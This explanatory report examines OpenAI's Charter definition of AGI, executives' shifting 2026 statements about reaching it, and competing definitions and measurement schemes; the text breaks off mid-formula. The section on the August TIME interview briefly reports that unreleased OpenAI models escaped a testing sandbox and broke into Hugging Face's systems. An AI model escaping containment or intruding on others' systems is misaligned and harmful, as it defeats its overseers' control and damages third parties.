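# OpenAI's definition of AGI and what an "internal AGI" declaration in 2026 would mean

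## What OpenAI has said about reaching AGI in 2026

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to see that everyone gained from it. People use the term AGI loosely for an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that humans do, rather than only play chess or only translate. OpenAI's best-known definition focuses more on economic work. Its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

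In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME magazine that he expected the company to have AGI by the end of the year, as an internal system. An internal system is a model, or a set of models, that OpenAI has and may use itself but has not released to customers. This was the most specific of several statements about AGI that Altman and his colleagues made during 2026, which are not very consistent with one another.

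The Charter is little help in sorting them out. It defines AGI in one clause of the sentence that states OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Most of the rest is promises about how OpenAI will act as AGI is developed. For instance, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first. The Charter doesn't set a test for AGI or name anyone who would decide that a system had passed one.

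A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that would decide whether AGI had been reached. That company, OpenAI Group PBC, has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, which means it is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation appoints those directors and can remove them. By OpenAI's figures at the time of the restructuring, the Foundation owned about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Share sales since then will have changed these numbers. Microsoft is also a commercial partner, but neither it nor the other investors choose the board.

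For years, the word AGI had contractual force between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's nonprofit board would have restricted Microsoft's access to future technology. Fortune also cited a Wired report that OpenAI staff had argued over whether to publish a paper on measuring AI progress, because the paper might make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. An executive's claim that "we have AGI" might have had legal consequences in those years. The two companies dropped the last of these terms in April 2026, and such claims have carried less legal risk since then.

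A declaration here means a formal statement by OpenAI, as a company, that it has reached AGI. A forecast that it soon will, or an executive's personal opinion that it already has, is not a declaration. Headline writers in 2026 often conflated the three.

### From January to July

Altman sounded rather tired of the term "AGI" as 2026 began. In August 2025, Fortune had noted that he was backing away from it, which the magazine found striking because his company had raised billions on the idea. A few months later, he suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", the phrase Windows Central used in its headline.

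In early 2026, Sam Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". Within days he took most of it back, saying he had meant it "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that getting to AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably no big one. Both statements appear in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026), a copy of a short post from The Verge. Taken literally, the correction means that OpenAI's chief executive thought at the time that the company did not have AGI and still needed several research results to get there. He didn't name the breakthroughs, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has made them.

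Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another of its founders, said of AGI in the spring, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there." *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reported the remark on 2 April. He thought it "extremely clear" that AGI would arrive "within the next couple years". He expected it to be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than at others, but with a minimum level of ability that covered almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Around the same time, he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the long argument over how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI".

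Brockman did not explain what he meant by 70 percent of the way. He could have meant that current models already do 70 percent of the relevant tasks, that 70 percent of the research is done, or only that he felt fairly close. His floor of intellectual tasks on a computer also differs from the Charter's standard because it leaves out economically valuable work such as nursing, plumbing and most of construction.

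On another occasion Brockman put progress toward AGI at 80 percent. He said the models are "smart and capable but they're not fully connected to the world", and that society is still working out how to integrate them. techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026), again copied from The Verge, reports the remark along with the Verge writer's open derision. Altman had told Forbes that the gap was scientific, whereas Brockman was describing a gap in deployment, meaning connections to other software, permissions and working habits. If Brockman is right, a company could close much of the distance without a better model, which would not be possible on Altman's account.

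In July, Altman changed terms again and said that the singularity had arrived, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The singularity usually means a point at which AI advances so fast that people can no longer follow or control it, which on most accounts comes after AGI. Altman does not seem to have publicly concluded that AGI had therefore arrived too, since a month later he was still putting it in the future.

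### The TIME interview of 26 August

*Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), published by TIME on 26 August, draws on extensive interviews with OpenAI's leaders. The company was having a difficult summer. During cybersecurity testing, some of its unreleased models had escaped from a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had also overtaken it in revenue. OpenAI's next model, Astra, was about a week from launch, and TIME's reporter watched a demonstration in which 16 AI agents worked together on a research-level mathematics problem.

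Altman made two separate remarks about AGI in the interview. In one, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), he said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and he called that "a very AGI-like thing". He did not say that Astra was AGI, and a model can do one AGI-like thing while failing at many others.

The other remark, the forecast, is the most important part of the interview, but eWeek paraphrases it instead of quoting it: Altman "expects an internal system the company would call AGI by the end of 2026". His exact words matter because they would show whose judgment he was predicting. If he said "a system I would call AGI", he was predicting his own opinion, and only he could make the forecast false. A forecast of "a system we would call AGI" would depend on the company's judgment, which would seem to require some agreement inside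 OpenAI, perhaps even a process for reaching it. eWeek's wording suggests he meant the company, but a paraphrase is weak evidence of which pronoun he used.

Either way, Altman did not promise an announcement. His forecast could come true without OpenAI publicly calling any system AGI. Almost immediately, Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), an issue of a newsletter widely read by AI engineers, dropped this distinction and said that Altman "estimates they'll declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026". If eWeek reported Altman's sentence correctly, the newsletter added the part about declaring AGI.

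The system he had in mind was probably not Astra, or not only Astra. Astra already existed when he spoke, and if he had thought it was AGI, he would hardly have said that AGI would come by the end of the year. A week later, on 2 September, he told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". This suggests that he expected the internal system to be a successor to Astra. It isn't conclusive, because Astra was released the next day and "coming soon" could have included it.

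The same eWeek article also contains a reason to doubt the date. OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, while it checked model behaviour and tested stronger safeguards. Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". If the internal system depended on that run, the pause left less time to meet the forecast.

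Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said Astra was the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had aimed to have by September 2026. This milestone is more concrete because an intern who helps with AI research has a fairly definite job. One can at least imagine checking whether a model does that job, though people may disagree about whether Astra does. Nobody at OpenAI has described the end-of-year system as specifically.

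### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In a briefing for reporters, Brockman made the strongest remarks of anyone at the company that year. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model." He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

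At the same briefing, a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached, and he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes his answer from an account in The New Stack, a technology news site.

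Brockman came about as close to declaring AGI as he could without doing so. He gave his own opinion, hedged it with talk of feeling and of how future observers might look back, and did not say yes when asked directly whether the company was declaring AGI. Altman had also used the word "spiritual", to withdraw his claim in Forbes, but Brockman used it to explain why a formal claim was no longer needed.

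At the start of April, Brockman thought OpenAI was 70 to 80 percent of the way to AGI and would reach it in the next couple of years. Five months later, he thought it had. Progress may have been much faster than he expected, or his idea of AGI may have become easier to satisfy. We can't tell which from his statements alone, because he gave no measure on either date.

Brockman more or less conceded the problem in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that people have their own definitions of AGI and that "it's almost this blurry thing". In its early days OpenAI had pictured a single moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". Pressed on whether AGI requires a model that goes on learning after its training, he answered that the mechanism is a detail, and that what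 matters is whether the system behaves as one would expect of "a real AI", one that can learn from its user and adapt to what that user needs. This is yet another standard, and it doesn't mention economically valuable work. Elsewhere in the interview Brockman talks of wanting "to build one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for home and office, using AGI more or less as the name of a product.

Siegler, a technology writer and investor, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI was using it as one. He thought the performance flippant. He wrote that nothing would change overnight and that the slogan distracted from a detail he considered far more important: earlier models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. He has a point about the incentives. OpenAI was preparing for a possible public offering by 2027, and a founder's opinion that the company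 has reached its goal is easy to give and attracts press coverage. That doesn't mean Brockman was insincere or wrong.

OpenAI made a formal finding about Astra in cybersecurity, where it had a written standard for what a model must be able to do. Axios reported that the company designated Astra its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its safety policy, and slowed the release to do more safety testing. OpenAI has published no such standard for AGI and gave reporters only a slogan on the subject.

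### The position in early December

As of 7 December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have formally declared AGI. If anything, Altman's latest remarks point away from a declaration. On a podcast from the investment firm a16z, released on 6 December, he said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Newsweek). In July he had said the singularity was already here.

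He spoke there mostly about limits. He wants governments to restrict how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He was especially wary of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human input. He said his confidence that OpenAI could fully "push the button" on that without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and admitted that he had found this conclusion hard to accept. Newsweek did not report whether OpenAI by then had the internal system he had predicted in August.

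The forecast period ends in a little over three weeks. Waiting for an announcement won't settle whether the forecast was right, because OpenAI could have AGI and say nothing, or could announce a system that most people would not accept as AGI. What does the Charter's definition require of a system? Who can judge a system that outsiders cannot use? What would follow if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, now that its contract with Microsoft no longer depends on the answer?

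## What the Charter definition requires, phrase by phrase

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". OpenAI attached no measure, list of occupations or date to this phrase, and didn't say which humans the systems must outperform. Anyone who applies the definition has to choose these details, and people choose differently.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) scored the Charter definition "partial" on all five of its criteria, including whether it can be measured and whether its meaning would stay stable over time. Only one person did the scoring, so the scores shouldn't carry much weight. The gaps behind them are harder to dispute, because the definition doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, what the system may cost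 or which period's economy applies.

### "Highly autonomous systems"

"Highly autonomous", read most strictly, means that no person takes any step between the start of a job and its end. Few human workers would meet that standard. An accountant, for example, gets clients from a colleague, asks the clients questions and has a partner sign the accounts. On a looser reading, a person sets the goal and the system then works alone for a long stretch.

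The closest thing to an official commentary is *The OpenAI Mission*, a blog post that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote when the company set up its first for-profit arm in 2019. It favours the looser reading. They wrote "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems", and they imagined a computer doing its work "with minimal human input", which still allows some input.

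Neither text specifies how long a system must work unsupervised. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a group that evaluates AI models, comes closer. It defines AGI as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. A system that worked alone for an afternoon and then needed new instructions would fail METR's definition but might pass OpenAI's.

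OpenAI now expects people to keep a good deal of the work. In *Built for broad benefit*, it describes the human role as setting direction, making tradeoffs and applying judgment, and expects that role to grow in importance as AI improves. Managers are paid a lot to do this work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks that OpenAI researchers built from 44 occupations, puts the total yearly pay of American general and operations managers at $477 billion, the most of any occupation it covers. Work that people keep because they do it better counts against calling a system AGI, but not work they keep only to stay in charge, since the system could still outperform them at it.

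Because the Charter says "systems", in the plural, OpenAI could count a fleet of specialised models that together beat people at most work. One might draft contracts, another write software and a third answer customers, though none could do the others' jobs. Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, a Fortune profile of Brockman, restated the definition as "an autonomous system", and other writers have made the same change. Under that wording, a single system would have to beat people at most work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that OpenAI's wording, unlike many other definitions, does not explicitly emphasise generality.

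That is probably close to what OpenAI's founders had in mind, even though it sounds like a loophole. Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company", and no company needs an employee who can do every job in it. The harder problem with a fleet is deciding what counts as part of it, because its members will use search engines, databases and tax software that do part of the work. People use these tools too, so a fair comparison would give the human the same ones.

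### "Outperform humans"

"Outperform" means to do better than, so matching humans isn't enough. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's wording with Microsoft's statement that AGI is often seen as the point where an AI can "match human performance at all tasks". Microsoft's version sets a lower bar for each task but allows no exceptions, while OpenAI's sets a higher bar but allows many, so a system could meet either one and fail the other. Ties are also common in practice. The headline GDPval results count both the cases where graders preferred the AI's work and those where they thought it was as good as the professional's. On a strict reading, only the cases where they preferred the AI's work would count.

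The Charter doesn't specify in what respect a system must outperform humans. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 Scientific American article, that GPT-6 Astra, which he has been using, does nothing he couldn't do himself and is only faster. By his account, Astra outperforms him in speed but not in quality. Speed can't be enough without some minimum quality, or a program that instantly produced bad translations would outperform translators. Since the definition concerns economic work, a reasonable reading is that a system outperforms a person if a well-informed employer, paying the full cost of each, would choose the system's work. This reading takes quality, speed and cost into account together, although the Charter doesn't require it.

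Even quality alone is hard to judge. When Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare work from their own field without knowing who had made it, two graders agreed only 71 percent of the time. A system could also do better than its human counterpart on most days and still be a worse hire because of rare disasters, which an average can hide. The graders rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use.

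"Humans" could mean the median worker in each job, an expert or a whole team. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a "Competent" system as one that reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. It classes OpenAI's threshold as closest to "Virtuoso", which seems too strict. If a system kept accounts better than 60 percent of working bookkeepers, most people would say it outperformed bookkeepers, and the unqualified word "humans" gives little reason to demand more. However, other attempts to make the idea measurable also use a standard above the median. METR specifies expert level, and the professionals behind GDPval's tasks had 14 years of experience on average.

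A single worker may be the wrong standard of comparison. No one runs a hospital or designs an airliner alone, and a system that outperformed each member of a design team at that person's tasks might still fail to design the airliner.

The Charter also leaves open whether the humans may use AI. GDPval compared models with unaided experts, but in many offices fewer experts now work without AI. If the humans may use the system being tested, it has to do better alone than with a person's help. Hardly any tool would pass, so the comparison should probably be with people who don't have the system.

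### "Most economically valuable work"

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it could be half of all tasks, hours worked, jobs or wages. The choice between tasks and jobs makes a large difference. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that AI could do about 1 percent of American jobs entirely, without significant human oversight. For more than a quarter of employment, it could do between 90 and 99 percent of the work. A system that did 95 percent of a job would get no credit if the unit were the whole job, and nearly full credit if the unit were the task. The figures are dated because they rest on research from 2024, but nearly all jobs have some part that is hard to automate.

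*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects to the word "valuable" because a definition built on economic value assumes that other work is worth less, which is a moral judgment. A parent's care for a child earns no wage, so it doesn't count under the definition. Morris and colleagues add that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may not have a well-defined economic value. Aguilera Briones makes the opposite complaint, that a machine can displace a worker through cost and scale without matching anything in the worker's mind. These objections suggest that the Charter's "AGI" is a claim about work, and that one shouldn't infer much from it about intelligence.

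Whether the definition requires deployment matters most for an internal system. If a system must already have produced economic value to count as AGI, OpenAI could hardly have an internal AGI, because an unreleased system has done little work for anyone outside the company. Morris and colleagues noticed that the wording could imply this requirement, and recommended judging a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. The Charter's text supports this approach, because OpenAI promises in it to use any influence it obtains "over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, which makes sense only if AGI can exist before anyone deploys it.

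### The definition as a weighted share

With these choices in view, the core of the definition fits on one line:

S = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) > 1/2

Here n is the number of kinds of work on the list, which might be occupations or tasks. The weights w₁ to wₙ are how much each kind of work counts, and they might be hours, wages, or 1 for every item. The value b₁ is 1 if the system beats the human comparator at the first kind of work and 0 if it doesn't, and b₂ to bₙ are defined the same way for the others. S is the share of all the work, by weight, at which the system beats the comparator. The system meets the definition if S is more than one half and the system also counts as highly autonomous.

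The table describes an imaginary economy of 100 workers. All the figures are invented, and everyone works the same number of hours.

| Occupation | Workers | Yearly wage | Total wages | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 12 | $130,000 | $1,560,000 | AI |
| Bookkeeper | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 | AI |
| Customer service agent | 12 | $40,000 | $480,000 | AI |
| Translator | 2 | $60,000 | $120,000 | AI |
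| Nurse | 24 | $80,000 | $1,920,000 | Human |
| Builder | 40 | $50,000 | $2,000,000 | Human |
| All | 100 | | $6,580,000 | |

If every occupation counts equally, the AI outperforms humans in four of the six, or 67 percent, and is AGI. If occupations are weighted by hours worked, its share is only 36 percent, because those four employ 36 of the 100 workers. If they are weighted by wages, its share is 40 percent ($2,660,000 of $6,580,000), so the system is not AGI by either hours or wages.

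Other choices matter as much. If the AI has to beat an expert in each occupation, and it beats the median software developer but not an expert one, it wins three of the six occupations. More than half are required, so it now fails even by number of occupations. Or suppose that nurses spend a third of their hours on records and planning, and that the AI does this part better. If we count tasks instead of whole jobs, the AI is credited with another $640,000 in wages and reaches 50.2 percent of all pay, just enough to pass. By hours it reaches 44 percent and still fails. If physical occupations don't belong on the list, the AI wins every occupation that remains.

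### A system that wins at every desk job

Real economies also include a great deal of physical work. In the best-known estimate of how much American work could be done from home, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman classified occupations in 2020 using survey answers about things like email use and working outdoors. They found that 37 percent of jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid about 46 percent of all wages. More recently, Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used a language model to label every task in the US government's database of occupations. It found that 34 percent of tasks could be done remotely, but that only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group.

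The two sets of figures differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Dingel and Neiman asked what work people could do from home in a pandemic, when everyone accepted worse service, while Epoch AI's author asked what work software with control of a computer might take over. Measures from a single source can also diverge. The Federal Reserve's *The Ability to Work Remotely* (2021) has two indexes of remote occupations. Between 2003 and early 2020, these occupations' share of employment rose from 35 to 42 percent on the index based on physical presence, and from under 10 to almost 50 percent on the one based on remote communication.

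None of these figures is over half, so if physical work counts, a system that outperforms humans at every desk job but no physical job would not meet the definition. The share measured by wages is close, at 46 percent, but that estimate is six years old, and a modest shift in pay towards office work since then could already have pushed it over half.

If physical work doesn't count, the threshold is much lower. The system would need to outperform humans at only half of desk work, measured by pay. On Dingel and Neiman's figures, that half accounts for about 23 percent of all American wages.

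The plain meaning of "economically valuable work" includes physical work, such as a roofer's. Someone who wants to leave it out is amending the definition, perhaps sensibly. Morris and colleagues noted that the phrase might imply robotics, but inferred from OpenAI's closing of its robotics division in 2021 that the company didn't mean it to. This is thin evidence, because companies close divisions for many reasons. Morris and colleagues and METR both leave physical ability out of their own requirements for AGI, but they do so explicitly with the word "non-physical", which OpenAI could have used and didn't.

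The line between the two kinds of work isn't very clear either. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as "predominantly digital" if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. Registered nurses met the threshold, but the test contains no physical tasks, so a system could score well on the nursing tasks without being able to turn a patient over in bed.

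### High costs and human checking

OpenAI left cost out of the Charter, so its definition of AGI, taken literally, includes a system that does better work than people in most occupations but at ten times the cost. Employers would choose that system only where quality matters more than money, so it would fail the employer's version of "outperform". Aguilera Briones notes that researchers who survey experts about "high-level machine intelligence" use a definition in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers. Brockman and Sutskever did write of AI doctors available to everyone at very low cost, but as an example of AGI's benefits, not as a condition.

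Such a case could well arise with an internal system, since a laboratory can use far more computing power on one task than a customer would pay for. If cost counts, a system could also become AGI because computing got cheaper, with no change in what it can do. That would be fairly natural for a definition of economic performance, though odd for a definition of intelligence.

Checking the model's work is a more common source of added time and expense. Patwardhan and colleagues found that a professional took 404 minutes on average to do one of the study's tasks, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, was about 90 times faster than the professional and 474 times cheaper. The researchers then assumed that an expert reviews each attempt and redoes the task whenever the model's version isn't better than a professional's, which was 61 percent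 of the time. The expected time is the model's few minutes, plus 109 minutes of review, plus 61 percent of 404 minutes, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5's speed advantage falls from a factor of 90 to 1.12, and its cost advantage from 474 to 1.18.

Models have improved since then, but a better model can't remove the 109 minutes of review. Even if no attempt needed redoing, a person who spent that long on each check would finish only about three and a half times as fast as someone working alone. Review would probably get quicker as people learned what to look for. The researchers also left out the time supervisors spend checking human work, which biases the comparison against the model.

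This omission suggests that when a person has to check a system's every result, the system's autonomy depends on how extensive the check is. A junior lawyer whose drafts go to a partner is still doing legal work. If the system's drafts need only that kind of review, the check shouldn't count against its autonomy. But if they need a line-by-line review because nobody can predict where the errors will be, a person is doing a good part of the job, and the system is much less autonomous than its output suggests.

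While *GDPval* covered work that an expert could check in under two hours, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Runaway Risk Zone" of work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A company might hand such work to AI anyway, but nobody could say whether the system outperformed humans at it, so b would be unknown rather than 0 or 1.

### When success makes the work cheap

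The weights in the formula can change, and the system itself may change them. Suppose it wins work worth $60 of every $100 that the economy spends, and so qualifies as AGI. Competition then cuts the price of that work by three quarters. If people buy the same amount as before, they now spend $15 on it and still spend $40 on everything else. The system's success has reduced its share to 27 percent, so it no longer qualifies as AGI, even though it is as capable as before.

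Whether this would happen depends on how much more of the cheap work people buy. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. A sector that automates takes a shrinking share of spending if σ is below 1 and a growing share if σ is above 1. In the example, the system would end up with 43 percent of spending if σ were 0.5 and 86 percent if σ were 2.

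History has examples of both. Epoch AI's author points out that agriculture made up most of many pre-industrial economies but is now 1 to 2 percent of the American economy, largely because machines made food cheap and people can eat only so much. In Britain's Industrial Revolution, by contrast, powered looms made textiles a key part of the economy. The author treats 0.5 as a pessimistic floor for σ between remote and other work, and thinks values well above 1 are more likely. If he is right, the self-defeating case is less of a danger than it looks. But his evidence comes mostly from the pandemic and from studies of skilled and unskilled labour, which are only loosely comparable to an economy with AI workers.

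The same thing can happen inside a single occupation. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, argues that the tasks left to people may limit how good a service is, and can become more valuable as the tasks around them disappear. A lawyer whose research and drafting cost almost nothing could charge mainly for judgment and court appearances. If tasks were weighted by their prices at that point, most of the value of legal work would lie in what the lawyer still does.

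The obvious solution is to fix the weights at a base year, as statisticians do when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods, but a poorly chosen year could let a machine with narrow abilities qualify. *AGI Defined*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, jokes that if someone had written OpenAI's definition in the early 1900s, when agriculture accounted for 70 percent of the world's work, it would have described the internal combustion engine. The joke is a little unfair because a tractor needs a driver, so it isn't highly autonomous. But a driverless tractor that couldn't read might qualify as AGI under the weights of 1900.

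On balance, the value of work should be fixed at its level in a recent year that OpenAI names before testing. Otherwise, a system could fail the standard because it had succeeded at the work. One candidate is 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter, because nobody could suspect the company of picking that year to suit a particular model. According to Aguilera Briones, some forecasters already do something similar, using a threshold of more than 90 percent of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

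Using a base year gives no weight to work invented later. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that as the cost of producing answers approaches zero, the value of human work will shift to choosing goals and verifying results. Much of that work may have hardly existed in 2018. A system could therefore meet the definition using 2018 weights while people still earned most of the income in the economy. AGI in OpenAI's sense therefore needn't make human labour marginal.

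### A mission statement used as a test

It may be a mistake to expect a precise test from the Charter's eleven words. OpenAI wrote them to say what the company was for, and a purpose can be useful without a way to measure it, just as hospitals work for people's health without a formula for it. A precise test written in 2018 would probably be outdated by now, since nobody knew then which abilities would come first. According to Goldman, Brockman described AGI in 2025 as a "continuous process", and if that's right, any exact line would be somewhat arbitrary. Even Aguilera Briones grants that the economic approach has a strength, because it ties an abstract argument to what AI does to work, which is what most people care about. Siegler is more critical and takes the definition's looseness as proof that no one could ever agree on what AGI means.

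AGI stopped being only a statement of purpose in 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Someone then had to be able to decide which technologies were pre-AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, remarks that such an agreement needs "something a little more concrete" than the Charter's sentence, and the companies later adopted a test based on profits.

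The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival has the same problem. OpenAI suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but nobody can estimate that chance without some idea of what would count as success.

A loose definition also suits a company with several audiences. Aguilera Briones observes that economic definitions can help the same firm argue that AGI is still far off when talking to regulators and that it is arriving when raising money. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity without changing the Charter by publishing a separate test that specifies the occupations, the weights, the human comparator and the base year. If it declares AGI before doing so, it can choose all four after seeing the results.

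## Other definitions of AGI and where their verdicts differ

OpenAI has never published such a test. But it has described AGI in several other ways since 2018, and a system could fit one description but not another.

### OpenAI's alternatives to the Charter

In OpenAI's February 2023 blog post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition drops the Charter's requirements of autonomy and economic value, so a system that only answered questions and never finished a job by itself could meet it. Altman also hoped that everyone would get "help with almost any cognitive task", which fits an adviser at least as well as a worker. "Generally" adds a requirement of breadth, which the Charter lacks if a group of specialized systems can meet its definition. But "smarter" is even harder to measure than "outperform", because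 work has a market price.

The phrase is still in use. On the day OpenAI released Astra, The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gave it as the company's definition and didn't mention the one in the Charter. Readers who relied on that article judged Brockman's claim by a different standard from those who had read the Charter.

In July 2024 the press got hold of a scale that OpenAI had drawn up to track its own progress. The Enlightened Spectator, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, lists its five levels:

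1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can help with invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization

According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at Level 1 and about to reach Level 2, which they described as basic problem-solving on a par with someone who has a doctorate but no tools. The scale adds intermediate stages that the Charter lacks, but none of them is labelled AGI. OpenAI left a longer paper on such levels unpublished. In January 2025, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said of the five levels that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported that he hoped the levels would give a more specific idea of progress than a yes or no. Level 5 comes closest to the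 Charter's definition because most organizations do economically valuable work.

In August 2026, Altman told TIME that inventing new things that matter is "a very AGI-like thing". That description is closer to Level 4. It adds originality, which the Charter doesn't require and most paid work doesn't involve, and leaves out breadth.

Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in a remark Siegler quoted at the time of the launch. This may well be an accurate account of how OpenAI's founders use the word, but it has no testable criteria, so no system could ever fail to meet it.

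### Google DeepMind's levels

Researchers outside OpenAI have mostly tried to define AGI in a way that lets them score systems. Morris and colleagues score how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. They class AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as "Superhuman Narrow AI". They class the ChatGPT of 2023 as only "Emerging AGI" because it covered a wide range of tasks but did most of them about as well as an unskilled person. The next level, "Competent AGI", requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They think this level best fits what people had usually meant by AGI.

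Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent. They could therefore count a very capable system as AGI even if its owners kept it under close control, though it might not qualify under the Charter.

"Levels of AGI" leaves the test for others to write. It defines its levels by performance on "most" tasks, but a footnote suggests the pass mark should be "a very high percentage", and many systems could meet the first standard and miss the second. Its criterion for failure is more definite, since a tester can show that a system isn't AGI at a given level by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately.

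Dividing systems into narrow and general is crude. A system that can do the work of 20 professions is hardly narrow, but it isn't obviously general either. For this reason, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, describes five levels, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

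*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) extends DeepMind's approach. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning, planning and self-control, and the ability to handle social situations. For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. An outside party would audit the tasks and the results. The system would receive a percentile for each faculty, relative to the adult sample, but no overall score, and the paper sets no threshold for AGI.

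In the 2023 scheme, a system that keeps accounts is compared with people who know how to keep accounts, while in the 2026 scheme it is compared with the general public, most of whom don't. A system could therefore score above the 2026 median on every faculty and still be worse at bookkeeping than a working bookkeeper. The Charter definition is about performance at work of this kind.

### The well-educated adult

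*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten domains drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain carries 10 points, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI. Testers can grade the answers by hand, and the tasks are often very simple, such as judging whether "tref" rhymes with "gref". OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57, with zero for storing long-term memories.

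Adding up points can hide a serious gap, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit. A system could score 90 and be unable to retain anything it learned, which they compare to amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, and combines the domain scores with an adjustable exponent p:

score = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

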